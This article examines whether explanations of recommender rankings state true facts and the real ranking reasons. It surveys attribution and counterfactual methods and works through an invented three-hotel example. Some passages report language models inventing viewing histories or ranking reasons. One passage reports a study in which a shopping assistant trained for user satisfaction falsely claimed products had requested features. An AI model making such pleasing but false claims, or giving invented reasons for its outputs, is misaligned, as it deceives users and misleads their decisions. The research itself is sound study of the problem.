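# Explanations of AI Recommendations: Stating Only Verified Facts and the Real Reasons for a Ranking

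## What an explanation of a ranking claims

A recommender system chooses which items, such as films, hotels or products, to show a person and in what order. Search pages do much the same when a query matches more results than anyone will read. *How we work* (2025), Booking.com's guide for customers, describes the site's search results as the recommendation system that customers use most. A line of text beside an item now often offers a reason why it was selected or ranked where it was. Amazon announced one such feature, Help Me Decide, in October 2025. It picks a single product for a shopper who has looked at several similar ones without buying. The accompanying text covers the product's features, reviewers' opinions and how the product fits with the shopper's earlier purchases.

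A ranker scores and orders the items, and a generator, usually a language model, writes the explanation. The two may be the same program, or they may share little more than the name of the top item.

### How a ranker orders items

Google's course on recommendation systems divides the work into three stages. Candidate generation narrows a large catalogue to the items worth considering, such as every hotel with a free room in Lisbon on the chosen dates. Scoring gives each candidate a number. Re-ranking then adjusts the order. For example, Expedia reserves the right, in *How our sort order works*, to place newly listed properties higher for a time so that travellers see them. A hotel's position may therefore be due to its guest rating or simply to its being new.

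Rankers differ mainly in the information they use to score items. A content-based ranker compares the properties of items, so it needs a record of those properties. In an example from Google Cloud's *Recommendation overview*, a person who watches two cute cat videos gets more videos of cute animals.

Collaborative filtering requires no such record, because it works from who chose what. Booking.com gives the example of Person A, who often books in Paris, Barcelona and Rome, and Person B, who books in those cities and also in Berlin and Madrid. The system may predict that Person A would like Berlin and Madrid too, without using any information about what either city is like. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui et al., 2026) describes many current versions as treating each user and each item as a bare ID. From past interactions, these systems learn a string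 of numbers for every ID, with no labels such as "quiet" or "romantic", and they estimate a user's interest in an item from the user's string and the item's string.

A language model can also do the ranking, by reading the user's history and the candidate items as text and generating recommendations. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from using the model only to help a traditional ranker, for example by turning item descriptions into numbers that the ranker can use. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT chooses products based on the query, what the system remembers about the user, data such as price and product description, and answers that the model generated before it processed any search results. If the shopper names a budget of $30, price counts for more. The model weighs these factors internally as it processes the text, so nobody can read the reasons from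 a table of weights.

Commercial rankers combine these factors. On Booking.com, a hotel needs to do well on clicks, bookings, and bookings minus cancellations. Those figures depend on review scores, prices, photos and much else. The commission the hotel pays, the customer's history and the habits of similar customers can also matter. The importance of each factor varies from case to case. Even when a customer sorts by price, the default factors may break ties between hotels.

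### Three claims in one sentence

The explanation "Recommended because it is quiet and you like quiet hotels" contains three claims, or statements that someone can check separately. The first is that the hotel is quiet, which reviews or a night's stay could settle. The second is that the user likes quiet hotels. The user knows whether this is true, and the site may have evidence of it in past bookings or in the filters the user set. The word "because" adds a third claim, that the hotel's quietness and the user's taste for quiet moved the hotel up the list. Someone can check this only by examining the ranker.

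Suppose a hotel recommendation comes with the explanation "We recommended this hotel because it is quiet and you like quiet hotels." Both facts are true, but the ranker has no data on noise, so the explanation is wrong. A ranking reason is a factor that changed the item's score or position. Quietness is an invented reason here, meaning a stated reason that had no effect on the ranking.

An explanation can also give the real reason for a ranking but be wrong about the item. Booking.com gets its information about hotels from the hotels themselves. If a hotel beside a motorway listed itself as quiet, and a ranker placed it higher because of that entry, an explanation that it ranked well for being quiet would be right about the ranking but wrong about the hotel. Catching both invented reasons and false listings therefore requires checking the ranker as well as the facts about the hotel.

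### Factual and faithful

Researchers have not settled on names for these two kinds of correctness, and the first is called both "correctness" and "veracity". In *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025) propose a shared vocabulary for work on recommenders, taking the term "faithfulness" from earlier research. They define factuality as avoiding falsehoods, and faithfulness as agreement between statements and the beliefs or processes underlying them. An explanation of a ranking is then factual if what it says about the item, the user and the world is true, and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the ranking.

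Maes and colleagues ask for both, which they call "broad truthfulness". They divide faithfulness into sincerity, meaning that the explanation is consistent with what the system recommends, and transparency, meaning that the reader gains real insight into the mechanism. They call an explanation misleading if it persuades people but falls short of broad truthfulness.

Maes and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two made-up explanations for the film *The Bourne Identity*. In one, a content-based recommender suggests the film to someone who liked *Casino Royale* because it is "also in Paris". This is factually wrong because, although much of *The Bourne Identity* takes place in Paris, the 2006 *Casino Royale* does not. Their truthful version is that both films are action-packed spy movies with well-known actors.

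In their other example, the recommender is a collaborative filter. The user reads that the film is a suitable choice because it is an action movie with a spy protagonist, like the James Bond and *Mission: Impossible* films that the user prefers. All of this is true of the film, but the filter recommended it because people who liked those other films also liked this one, not because it compared protagonists. The corrected text refers to those people, but it still describes the earlier films as action movies with a spy protagonist, a category that a pure collaborative filter does not contain. A stricter version would just name the films.

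The Paris sentence probably shows both failures, although the two examples seem to show one each. Maes and colleagues, discussing the limits of language models, cite it as a case where the system misidentifies the main reasons for its recommendation because it relies too much on the user's latest message. A shared setting that does not exist can hardly have been the reason for a match, unless the ranker's data contained the same error.

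Maes and colleagues mention two reasons a company might describe one kind of ranker as if it were another. It may want the system to look more advanced, or more respectful of privacy. The second reason fits the spy film rather well, because telling readers that similar users liked the film would remind them that the site tracks what people watch, and telling them that it is about spies would not.

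In research on explaining AI systems more generally, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make a similar distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judges cannot rate faithfulness by reading explanations, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation of it. Such judges rate plausibility instead, so they would rate the sentence about the spy protagonist highly.

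A good recommendation does not show that its explanation is true. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision it accompanies. The hotel at the top of a list may be an excellent choice for the user even though the reason given beside it is false.

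### Explanation after the fact, and justification

Some explanations come straight from the ranker. If the ranker is a short formula or a set of rules, its terms are the reasons, and the generator only has to put them into words. Post-hoc explanations come from a separate process that runs after the ranking. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a common arrangement in which developers train a second model to produce explanations from the first model's inputs and outputs. A generator trained on example explanations learns what a good reason sounds like. Jacovi and Goldberg write that such a generator comes with no guarantee of faithfulness, and that plausibility dominates.

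A post-hoc explanation can still be true, because a separate process that probes the ranker carefully may recover the real reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg also caution against assuming that an "inherently interpretable" model must yield faithful explanations. They treat that label as a claim that needs proof. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that gives different weights to different parts of the input. Some researchers took those weights as a built-in explanation of the model's output, but later studies cast doubt on this.

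A justification tells the user why an item might suit them, whether or not this is why the item ranked where it did. *Justification vs. Transparency* (2023) distinguishes this from transparency, which faithfully exposes the reasoning behind the recommendation, whereas a justification conveys a conceptual model that may differ from the algorithm's. *J-Recs* (2020) presents a system that generates justifications. The system takes a product that an external algorithm has already recommended, a set of products that the user bought or rated highly, and data about the products. It uses these to search for the justifications that best reflect the user's preferences. The external algorithm's scores are not among the inputs, so any match between a justification and a reason for the ranking is due to chance or a shared pattern in the data.

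A text can honestly describe an item without explaining why it was recommended, as long as it is open about doing so. In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023), Balog, Radlinski and Petrov write of their generated texts, "We do not aim to explain *why* a given item was recommended". They want to give users relevant characteristics of the item to help them decide. Such a text has to be factual, but the test of faithfulness applies only if it gives a cause for the recommendation.

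In practice, it is easy to confuse a justification with an account of the ranking. The survey *Explainable Recommendation* (Zhang and Chen, 2018) moves within one sentence from why a system recommends an item to why the item suits the user. Amazon promises "clear explanations of why a product is right for you", which is a justification by the definition above, although the shopping history it cites also feeds the recommendation. "Guests rate this hotel highly, and it stands on the beach" is also a justification. Putting "First because" in front of the same two facts turns it into a claim about the ranker's behaviour, and readers are entitled to take it as one.

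### How much an explanation can leave out

No single line of text could list everything that affects a position on Booking.com, and it doesn't have to. Maes and colleagues state that a faithful explanation may leave out non-essential information. Phillips and colleagues also allow for this, giving the example of a neuroscience professor who describes a finding in full technical detail to a colleague and much more simply to an undergraduate. The simpler description lacks nuances but can still be accurate at its own level of detail.

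Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that some loss is unavoidable. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so the two will always differ on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input than whether it is faithful.

An explanation can leave out some factors and still be faithful, but it should not invent any. Suppose that a hotel leads a list mainly because of its low price, with a small contribution from its photos. "First mainly because of its low price" is incomplete but faithful. "First because of its photos" names a real factor but misleads the reader about its importance. "First because of its garden", where the ranker has no data on gardens, is an invented reason, which the need for brevity does not justify. According to Maes and colleagues, an explanation becomes a problem when its framing gives the user an incorrect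 mental model of the system. They also caution that a sentence about one item should not suggest a general rule unless the rule holds. Someone who reads that one hotel came first because of its price may conclude that the site always puts cheap hotels first.

### Three hotels

A small invented example makes these distinctions easier to test. A booking site has three hotels to put in order, and its ranker scores each of them with one formula:

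score = 0.5 × guest rating + 0.3 × price advantage + 0.2 × commission

Each input runs from 0 to 1. Price advantage measures how cheap the hotel is relative to comparable hotels, and commission measures how much the hotel pays the site for a booking. The formula has no other inputs, and the site doesn't re-rank the results afterwards.

| Hotel | Guest rating | Price advantage | Commission | Score |
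|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

For Hotel A, the sum is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.75, which ranks it first.

Real rankers have many more inputs and rarely take such a simple form, but the three inputs used here are realistic. Expedia says the factors behind its default order include guest review scores, a property's price compared with others on the site, and how much Expedia earns from a booking. The amount it earns helps decide the order of properties with similar offers. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority collected and analysed rankings from hotel booking sites and found that boosts tied to commission are common and strongly influence the default ranking.

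Visitors to the site see this explanation next to Hotel A's name: "Hotel A is first because of its excellent guest rating and beach location." The hotel is on a beach, and its guests do think well of it.

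## Finding what moved an item up the list

A generator can give the true reason for Hotel A's position only if someone has first worked it out from the ranker. Of the two reasons beside the hotel's name, beach location is invented, because it is not among the formula's three inputs and so cannot have affected the order. Guest rating is an input, with the largest weight of the three, so checking whether it moved the hotel up takes some arithmetic.

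### Three calculations for Hotel A

The obvious first step is to split A's score of 0.75 into its parts. Guest rating contributes 0.40, commission 0.20 and price 0.15. Rating accounts for more than half of the score, so the explanation looks right.

But every hotel gets points for its rating, and B gets more than A. A's first place depends on its lead over the other hotels, so the second calculation subtracts B's points from A's. B scores higher on rating and price, so A leads only because of commission. A third calculation compares A with the average of the three hotels, and commission again contributes most to A's lead.

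| Calculation for Hotel A | Guest rating | Price advantage | Commission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in A's score | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Lead over Hotel B | −0.05 | −0.06 | +0.18 | +0.07 |
| Lead over the three-hotel average | +0.017 | −0.060 | +0.113 | +0.07 |

Dropping an input from the formula and ranking the hotels again tests whether that input put A first, and the same procedure can test a finished explanation. Without commission, A scores 0.55 and falls to last place, behind B with 0.66 and C with 0.57. Without guest rating, A still comes first, with 0.35 to C's 0.31 and B's 0.23. Guest rating adds to A's score but doesn't explain why A comes first, and an accurate explanation would mention the commission.

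Commission has the smallest weight in the formula, which shows how little the weights reveal about a particular order. An input can't separate items that barely differ on it, however much it weighs. Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025), in *ShaRP*, give an example with eight college applicants, whose score is 40% school grades, 40% test result and 20% essay. Ranking the same applicants by essay alone produces the same top four in the same order. (The fourth applicant ties with three others on the essay, so that place depends on how the ranker breaks ties.)

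*The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) divides the credit among the weights themselves. For Hotel A, this would draw attention to the site's decision to count commission at all, rather than to the amount the hotel pays.

### The Shapley value

The hotel formula is easy to take apart because each input has the same effect whatever the others are. Many rankers don't work like this. A low price might count only for hotels with a decent rating, for example, and then the credit for a good position depends on which input one considers first. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over every possible order. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperate. In a ranking, the inputs are the players, and the formula for the share of input i is:

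φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set, and v(S) is the payoff when only the inputs in S have their real values. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in payoff from adding i to S.

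For Hotel A, let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in S keep A's values and the rest come from one of the three hotels picked at random. When S is empty, v(S) is 0.68, the average score of the three hotels. Adding A's commission raises it to 0.793, then adding A's rating raises it to 0.81, and adding A's price lowers it to A's actual score of 0.75. Because the score is a weighted sum, each input changes it by the same amount in all six possible orders, so these changes are the Shapley values in the last row of the table.

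Shapley values always add up to the gap between the actual result and the average one. SHAP, the version for machine-learning models, is a common way to calculate attributions, the numbers that measure how much each input contributed. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) cautions that the SHAP score has no causal meaning by itself. For example, guest rating has a small positive value of 0.017, yet deleting it from the formula leaves A in first place.

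### From scores to positions

An item's position depends on the other items' scores as well as its own, so a change in its score may not move it. In the college example, raising the third-place applicant's essay mark from 4 to 5 would raise her score from 4.4 to 4.6, but she would still be third. An attribution for her score would credit the essay with the increase, even though the increase had no effect on the list.

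Pliatsika and colleagues therefore compute Shapley values for the position itself. They computed values for both score and position in a ranking of 189 US computer science departments, based on publications in four areas. Texas A&M is 34th. Interdisciplinary research contributes most to its score and theory lowers it, but all four areas improve its position. The calculation for position starts from the middle of the list, at 94.5. Systems research moves the department up by 20.78 places, artificial intelligence by 19.52, interdisciplinary work by 18.71 and theory by 1.95, which brings it to 33.54. The first three figures are too close for their order to mean much. The difference for theory matters more, because an explanation that called theory a weakness would be right about the score but wrong about the position.

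*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) addresses the problem that a ranking is a list, whereas the Shapley formula needs a single number. Someone has to choose which number to explain. It could be the position of one item, the make-up of the top ten, or the similarity between the original order and the order after a change. The paper measures similarity with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of items and runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. To hide an input, the method gives every item the same substitute value for it, so that the input no longer distinguishes between the items.

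For Hotel A's position, the method starts with all three inputs hidden, so the hotels tie and A's average position is 2. Averaged over the six orders in which the inputs can be restored, commission moves A up 1.5 places, price moves it down 0.5, and guest rating has an average effect of exactly zero. Together, these effects move A from an average position of 2 to first place.

Heuss and colleagues built an artificial ranker of job candidates to show the same effect. Their ranker cuts a candidate's score to a tenth if the candidate doesn't meet the minimum requirements, except for graduates of one favoured university. In one search, all the candidates meet the requirements, so the requirements don't affect the order. Ordinary SHAP values, which explain the individual scores, still rank the requirements as the most important factor, whereas the list-based values for the requirements are near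 zero. A booking site that wrote "first because it has a room free on your dates" would make the same mistake if every hotel on the page had a room free on those dates.

*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) uses a different quantity, the quality of the list, measured with NDCG, a standard score in search research that rises when the more relevant results are nearer the top. This suits an engineer who wants to know which inputs make the results good, but it suits a customer less well. If independent judges consider only Hotel B relevant, commission gets a negative value because it pushes B down, even though commission put A first. When no human judgements exist, *RankSHAP* can infer relevance from the ranker's own scores, which would probably avoid this result.

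The two groups also disagree about theory. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that RankingSHAP fails all four of their conditions for a sound attribution, which include that the values add up and that an input with no effect gets zero. Heuss and colleagues state that their method inherits such properties from SHAP. Both positions may be defensible, because the Shapley formula guarantees these properties for whatever quantity it is applied to, and the groups disagree about which quantity that should be.

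A customer who wonders why A is above B needs a comparison of just those two items. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) covers models that predict which of two items wins a "duel". Pliatsika and colleagues compute Shapley values for a pair by replacing one item's values with the other's. In their example, Georgia Tech ranks fifth and Stanford sixth because Georgia Tech's lead in systems outweighs Stanford's lead in every other area. The Shapley values sum to half the difference between the two items, because the baseline is the average of the pair. For A's score against B's, they would be half the figures in the second row of the table, with the same signs.

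### Tests of the attributions

Nobody has a list of the true reasons for a complicated ranking, so researchers test attributions indirectly. Heuss and colleagues trained rankers on two public collections of search data, one with 46 inputs per result and the other with 136. They estimated the Shapley values as precisely as they could, using 65,536 samples, and treated the estimate as the truth. Their method misplaced the three most important inputs by an average of 0.1 places in the 46-input collection and 0.7 in the 136-input collection. Ordinary SHAP values, averaged over the top five results, were off by 2.7 and 24.1 places, and random numbers by 21.1 and 66.9.

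Those differences are large, but the test uses the same definition of importance as RankingSHAP. It shows that RankingSHAP approximates importance under that definition well and that explaining scores one by one does not, but it can't show that the definition is right. Heuss and colleagues advise interpreting the results with caution because exact values may be impossible to obtain.

Chowdhury and colleagues tried to rebuild the ranker's order using only the attributions for words in the query and documents. For lists of ten documents from a ranker based on the language model BERT, their method achieved a Kendall's tau of 0.59, against 0.45 for RankingSHAP and 0.12 for random attributions. A tau of 0.59 means that about four pairs in five are in the right order. With 100 documents, their method's tau fell to 0.39, or roughly seven pairs in ten, so even the best method in the test left much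 of a long list unexplained.

They also asked 30 people to order five passages with the help of attributions shown as bar charts. Participants scored 0.56 with RankSHAP and 0.52 with RankingSHAP. They still scored 0.23 with random attributions, presumably because the passages themselves contained some clues.

Pliatsika and colleagues checked whether the contributions to an item's position add up to its actual position. Their method scored 1.00 out of 1, which is mostly to be expected because Shapley values add up by construction. Ordinary SHAP applied to scores got between 0.97 and 1.00. In their user study, seven people who saw explanations of positions answered 73% of questions correctly, against 67% for six people who saw explanations of scores. With only 13 participants, this is weak evidence that explaining positions helps people more.

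Computing time may matter more to a working site. The number of sets in the Shapley formula doubles with every extra input. Pliatsika and colleagues needed 0.02 seconds to explain one department's position exactly, and about 33 minutes to explain one person's position in a dataset of 3,546 people with ten inputs. Sampling and stored results cut the 33 minutes to 9.45 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy, but that is still too long for customers to wait for a page of hotels.

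### The smallest change that would remove an item

Counterfactual methods look for a change that would have led to a different recommendation. The change can be to the user's history or to the item.

*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) searches the user's history for the smallest set of actions, such as purchases, ratings and reviews, whose removal would change the top recommendation. In the paper's example, a site recommends a backpack to Alice because she bought hiking shoes, reviewed a camera and rated a power bank. If she had done none of these, the site would have recommended an iPad.

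Ghazimatin and colleagues' recommender represents users, items, reviews and categories as points in a network. It scores each item by how often a random walk along the links, which keeps jumping back to the user, ends up at that item. Their algorithm looks for the smallest set of the user's actions whose removal would put a different item on top. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so it considers one replacement item at a time. It calculates how much each action adds to the recommended item's lead over the replacement, then removes the actions that add most, one by one, until the replacement overtakes. After trying all the candidates, it keeps the smallest set it found. They prove that this set is always a minimum.

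A simpler method removes the actions that contribute most to the recommended item's score. Like the first calculation for Hotel A, it ignores that an action may support the rival just as much. For 500 Amazon users, with the replacement coming from the original top five, the simpler method needed 4.62 actions on average and PRINCE needed 3.41. When one user was shown a baby stroller, PRINCE traced the recommendation to a single high rating for a storage unit in the baby category, while the simpler method listed five actions, two of them about men's hair paste.

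Online workers rated the usefulness of PRINCE's explanations at 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.78 for explanations that traced a path through other users. The gap is small, and an explanation can be rated useful without being true. The proof is stronger evidence, but it holds only for this type of recommender.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation*, change the item instead. Their method, CountER, looks for the least that an item's aspects, such as battery or price, would have to worsen for it to drop out of the user's recommendations. The search penalises larger changes and changes to more aspects, and the item's score has to fall to that of the first item outside the list. With one aspect, CountER could explain from 63% of recommended items on the review site Yelp to 95% in Amazon's Kindle store. With several aspects, the range was 86%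 to 100%.

Hotel A shows a weakness in this approach. A would lose first place if its score fell by just over 0.07 points. That would take a cut of 0.14 in its guest rating, 0.23 in its price advantage or 0.35 in its commission. The smallest of these changes is to the rating, so a method of this kind would give guest rating as the reason. A would indeed lose first place with a rating below 0.66, but its rating is already lower than B's, and a reader would not guess that from the explanation.

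*Comparative Explanations via Counterfactual Reasoning in Recommendations* (Yu, 2025) makes the same objection with three pairs of headphones. Pair A ranks first, and battery life contributes the most to its score, although A has the worst battery of the three. CountER would give comfort as the reason, although B is more comfortable. Yu instead swaps two items' values for one aspect and checks whether their order reverses. For A and B, only swapping prices reverses the order, so price is the reason A ranks above B. For Hotels A and B, swapping guest ratings or prices would increase A's lead, and swapping commissions would put B first.

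Tan and colleagues define two measures for recommenders that help compare such methods. Necessity is the share of explanations for which the item drops off the list when the stated aspects are ignored for every item. Sufficiency is the share for which the item stays on the list when only those aspects are used. Commission passes both tests for Hotel A's first place. Guest rating fails both, because A still ranks first without it and B ranks first when it is the only input.

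On three sets of Amazon reviews, Yu found that CountER scored about 0.9 for sufficiency but only 0.50 to 0.53 for necessity, so in about half the cases the item would have stayed in the list without the aspect that supposedly put it there. Part of the explanation may be that CountER worsens one item, while the necessity test removes the aspect from all of them. Guest rating also fails for Hotel A when it is removed from every item. Yu's swaps raised necessity to 0.73–0.77, so about a quarter of those explanations still failed.

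Yu also compared the chosen aspects with those that users praised in their own reviews, and only about 9% matched. We can infer little about faithfulness from this, because people can like headphones for reasons that the ranker never considered.

### Where the calculations break down

All these methods change some inputs while holding others fixed, which causes trouble when inputs are correlated. For example, luxury hotels usually cost more. If a method hides a luxury hotel's price by substituting a hostel's, it creates a hotel that doesn't exist, and the ranker's response to it may mean very little. Chowdhury and colleagues list the assumption that inputs are independent among their method's limitations.

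Overlapping inputs can also make each other look less important. Suppose the ranker received nearly identical guest ratings from two websites and gave each a weight of 0.25. Each would get half the credit, and removing either one might not change the ranking because the other would remain. Treating them as a single input would solve the problem, but someone has to notice that they overlap.

One can also compute Shapley values for the learned numbers in a collaborative filter, but there are no words for what those numbers represent. CountER and Yu's method both need a ranker that takes named aspects as inputs, so they can't explain an existing filter whose only inputs are IDs. They get the aspects from reviews, by measuring how often and how favourably people mention each one.

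One solution is to build the ranker on named features from the start. *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) does this and passes the features with the largest Shapley values to a language model. Another is to explain the recommendation through the user's actions, as PRINCE does. An explanation like "Because you rated a storage unit highly" can be entirely faithful, but a parent learns nothing about the stroller from it.

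A ranking may also involve several stages, with the attribution covering only one. In their tests, Chowdhury and colleagues retrieved the 100 highest-scoring documents for each query and explained how a second model reordered them. These attributions can't show why a document never reached the second model. An attribution can also miss rules applied after scoring. If a booking site moves new hotels up at that point, an attribution for the score could wrongly credit a hotel's rating for its higher position.

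Methods that need only inputs and outputs could in principle treat the whole system as one ranker, but they would be slow. Chowdhury and colleagues allowed 5,000 altered samples per explanation. If each sample required a full search lasting a tenth of a second, one explanation would take more than eight minutes. It would be faster for the site to record every rule that moves a hotel and how far the hotel moved.

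Some disagreements come from explaining a model other than the ranker. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula and trained several models to predict them. All had low error, but their Shapley values differed. The true values were 24 for late payments and 25 for the use of available credit, but one neural network reversed their order, with 25.4 for late payments and 22.6 for credit use. Each set of values may describe its own model correctly. A company that explains its ranker through a second model trained to imitate it therefore risks giving the wrong reasons, because even a good imitation can reach similar scores for different reasons. Li adds that a single number cannot express a condition, such as a low price that helps only well-rated hotels.

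Other disagreements come from the point of comparison. Chowdhury and colleagues report that two earlier methods for explaining rankings gave contradictory attributions when their settings changed, and that a third gave nearly unrelated attributions for the same query when researchers changed the reference values. This can happen without any error. In the hotel example, Hotel A's guest rating contributes −0.05 compared with Hotel B, +0.017 compared with the average and +0.10 compared with Hotel C. "Hotel A is above Hotel C partly because guests rate it more highly" is therefore a faithful explanation, but the same sentence about Hotel B would be false.

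## How a separate text generator comes to invent reasons

A text generator that is separate from the ranker has to explain a ranking it did not produce, and the way developers train and prompt it can make an invented reason likely. For example, it can wrongly credit Hotel A's first place to its beach location even if nobody intends to mislead.

### Learning from customer reviews

A generator learns from examples, but rankers don't come with well-written explanations to learn from. Developers have often used customer reviews instead, because each one links a user, an item and an opinion. *Factual and Informative Review Generation for Explainable Recommendation* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement. A model predicts the rating a user would give an item and writes the review the user might post, which then serves as the reason for the rating.

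*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) traces how these systems developed. Att2Seq and NRT (both 2017) used recurrent neural networks, which process text word by word. PETER (2021) used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and PEPLER (2023) started from GPT-2, which had already been trained on general English text. XRec (2024) feeds a collaborative filter's learned numbers for the user and the item into the language model Llama 2. XRec's training examples are reviews that a language model has rewritten as explanations.

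The text became more fluent, but its content still came from customer reviews. A review records an opinion formed after the purchase, whereas the ranker ran beforehand, using inputs the customer may never have seen. A guest who praises the pool may have found the hotel by sorting on price. Sani and colleagues object that the method confuses what a customer thought with how the system produced its ranking.

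The samples include a PEPLER explanation of a film that reads "i 'm not going to give this movie away", and a PETER explanation that recommends a hotel for a short stay. Only 8% of the sentences PETER wrote about hotels were distinct, compared with 98% in the human reviews, so it reused the same few remarks for many hotels. If past guests often mention beaches, such a generator tends to produce phrases like "beach location" for Hotel A.

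### Reasons that never reach the generator

A text generator that isn't given the reasons for a ranking can only guess at them. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) tested generation with and without these reasons in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*. Their ranker recommends films by following paths through a knowledge graph, a network that links films to genres, actors and other properties. In one case, the path ran from a user to *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, then to the genre "drama film", and then to *Dark Water*.

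The researchers asked gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI, to explain 989 recommendations using 18 versions of a prompt. Each version included the path, films that the user had watched, both, or neither. Two of the researchers then read ten explanations from each version. When the prompt included the path, the model based its explanations on it and ignored the watched films if they were listed too. When the prompt included only the watched films, the model picked some of them as the basis for the recommendation. Its choice could match the path only by chance, because the path was not in the prompt.

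When the prompt contained neither, the model made up a viewing history or a taste for some genre. Two other models, Cogito and Gemma, did the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened, but the missing information seems to have been the cause, because the same model followed the real path when it had one.

### Prompts that assume a good reason

The wording of the prompt made invented reasons more likely. Every version instructed the model to explain the recommendation to the user, to be as detailed as possible and to output only the explanation. A model that follows these instructions cannot reply that the ranker's reason for choosing the film is unknown.

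The wording of a prompt can also imply that the reason is a good quality of the item. Xie and colleagues built a generator that retrieves existing reviews and puts a question to a question-answering model. The question is "what was great?" if the predicted rating is adjusted upwards for this user and item, and "what was not good?" if it is adjusted downwards. Using retrieved reviews makes the answer more likely to be true of the item. But for Hotel A, "what was great?" produces an answer about the beach or the friendly staff, because no guest would name the commission as something great.

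### Filling gaps with what usually goes together

Language models are trained on a lot of text about hotels, films and restaurants, and they can use this general knowledge in place of facts about a particular one. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of Zio's Italian Market in Florida, which a customer describes as a casual deli that is good for a sandwich or some bread to take away. The generator LLM2ER described made-to-order hot dishes and neatly set tables, and suggested the place for a small celebration. That description would fit many Italian restaurants, and the generator probably based it on text about them.

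The generator can also fill a gap from the user's latest message, as in Maes and colleagues' example of the false Paris setting. When a user has just asked for somewhere quiet, "quiet" is an obvious word to put in the explanation, even if the site has no data on noise.

### Training that rewards pleasing answers

Developers often continue a language model's training by rewarding the answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how this method affected a shopping assistant based on Llama 3 8B. In each test, a shopper wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and could choose among three products. The researchers varied whether the assistant's data on the cheapest product confirmed the feature, ruled it out, or left it unknown.

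Before the assistant was trained for the shopper's immediate satisfaction, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases where the data left this unclear and in 11.8% of cases where the data showed that the feature was absent. After training, these rates rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. The researchers also estimated what the model treated as true from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They concluded that the training had weakened the link between the facts and the model's claims, mostly without confusing the model about the facts. This was a small model trained explicitly for satisfaction, so commercial assistants may behave quite differently.

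One remedy is to ask for the rating later. In a study with human shoppers, *RLHS* (2025) compared an assistant trained on immediate ratings with one trained on ratings that accounted for what the shopper would later find out. Once the shoppers had learned the hidden features, they were significantly more satisfied with the second assistant. This works for a television's resolution, which the buyer will eventually discover. It would work less well for an invented ranking reason, because the buyer may never find out why the television was ranked first.

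People's ratings of explanations can also favour invented reasons, and a company that trained its generator on such ratings would be rewarding invention. Wardatzky and colleagues had 216 people rate explanations from five of their prompts on six qualities, including transparency and satisfaction. Explanations based on the real path came last, with an average of 3.12 out of 5. The highest average, 3.63, was for explanations from a prompt that asked for transparency but supplied no information about the ranker or the user's tastes.

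Two features of the study may have exaggerated the preference. The path explanations were only about one sentence long, and people tended to rate longer texts more highly. The participants were also judging recommendations for someone else, so they couldn't recognise a false viewing history. Users reading their own recommendations would notice if an explanation cited a film they had never seen, but they would have much more trouble noticing that a film they had seen played no part in the recommendation.

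Text can please readers without containing anything false. Wang and colleagues warn that generators tend to describe an item's strengths and play down its faults, and they suggest adding a reward for objectivity during training.

### Checking explanations claim by claim

Kabongo and Guigue measured how much of the generated text was supported by customers' reviews. They tested Att2Seq, NRT, PETER, PEPLER, XRec and CER, a version of PETER designed to make the text agree with the predicted rating. They used Amazon reviews of toys, clothes, beauty products, sports equipment and mobile phones.

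They first used a language model, Llama 3 8B, to split each review into claims, each limited to one opinion about one aspect of the product, and to label each claim positive, negative or neutral. In their example, a customer writes that a sweater was a gift for a sister, the material feels cheap, it runs true to size and the design is cute. The remark about the gift doesn't describe the product, so three claims remain. A fixed template then joins them into a reference explanation, in which the user would appreciate the sweater for its design, may dislike the material and seems indifferent to the sizing.

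A generated explanation goes through the same splitting. Suppose that it contains n claims, s′₁ to s′ₙ, and that the reference contains m claims, s₁ to sₘ. If e is the reference and e′ the generated explanation, the two main measures are:

precision = (1/n) × Σₖ f(s′ₖ, e)

recall = (1/m) × Σₗ f(sₗ, e′)

Here f is a score, assigned by another language model (Llama 3.1 8B), for how well a text supports a claim. Precision is how well the reference supports the generated text's claims on average, and recall is how well the generated text supports the reference's claims on average. If f were 1 for support and 0 for none, a generated text that praised the sweater's cute design and warmth would have a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3.

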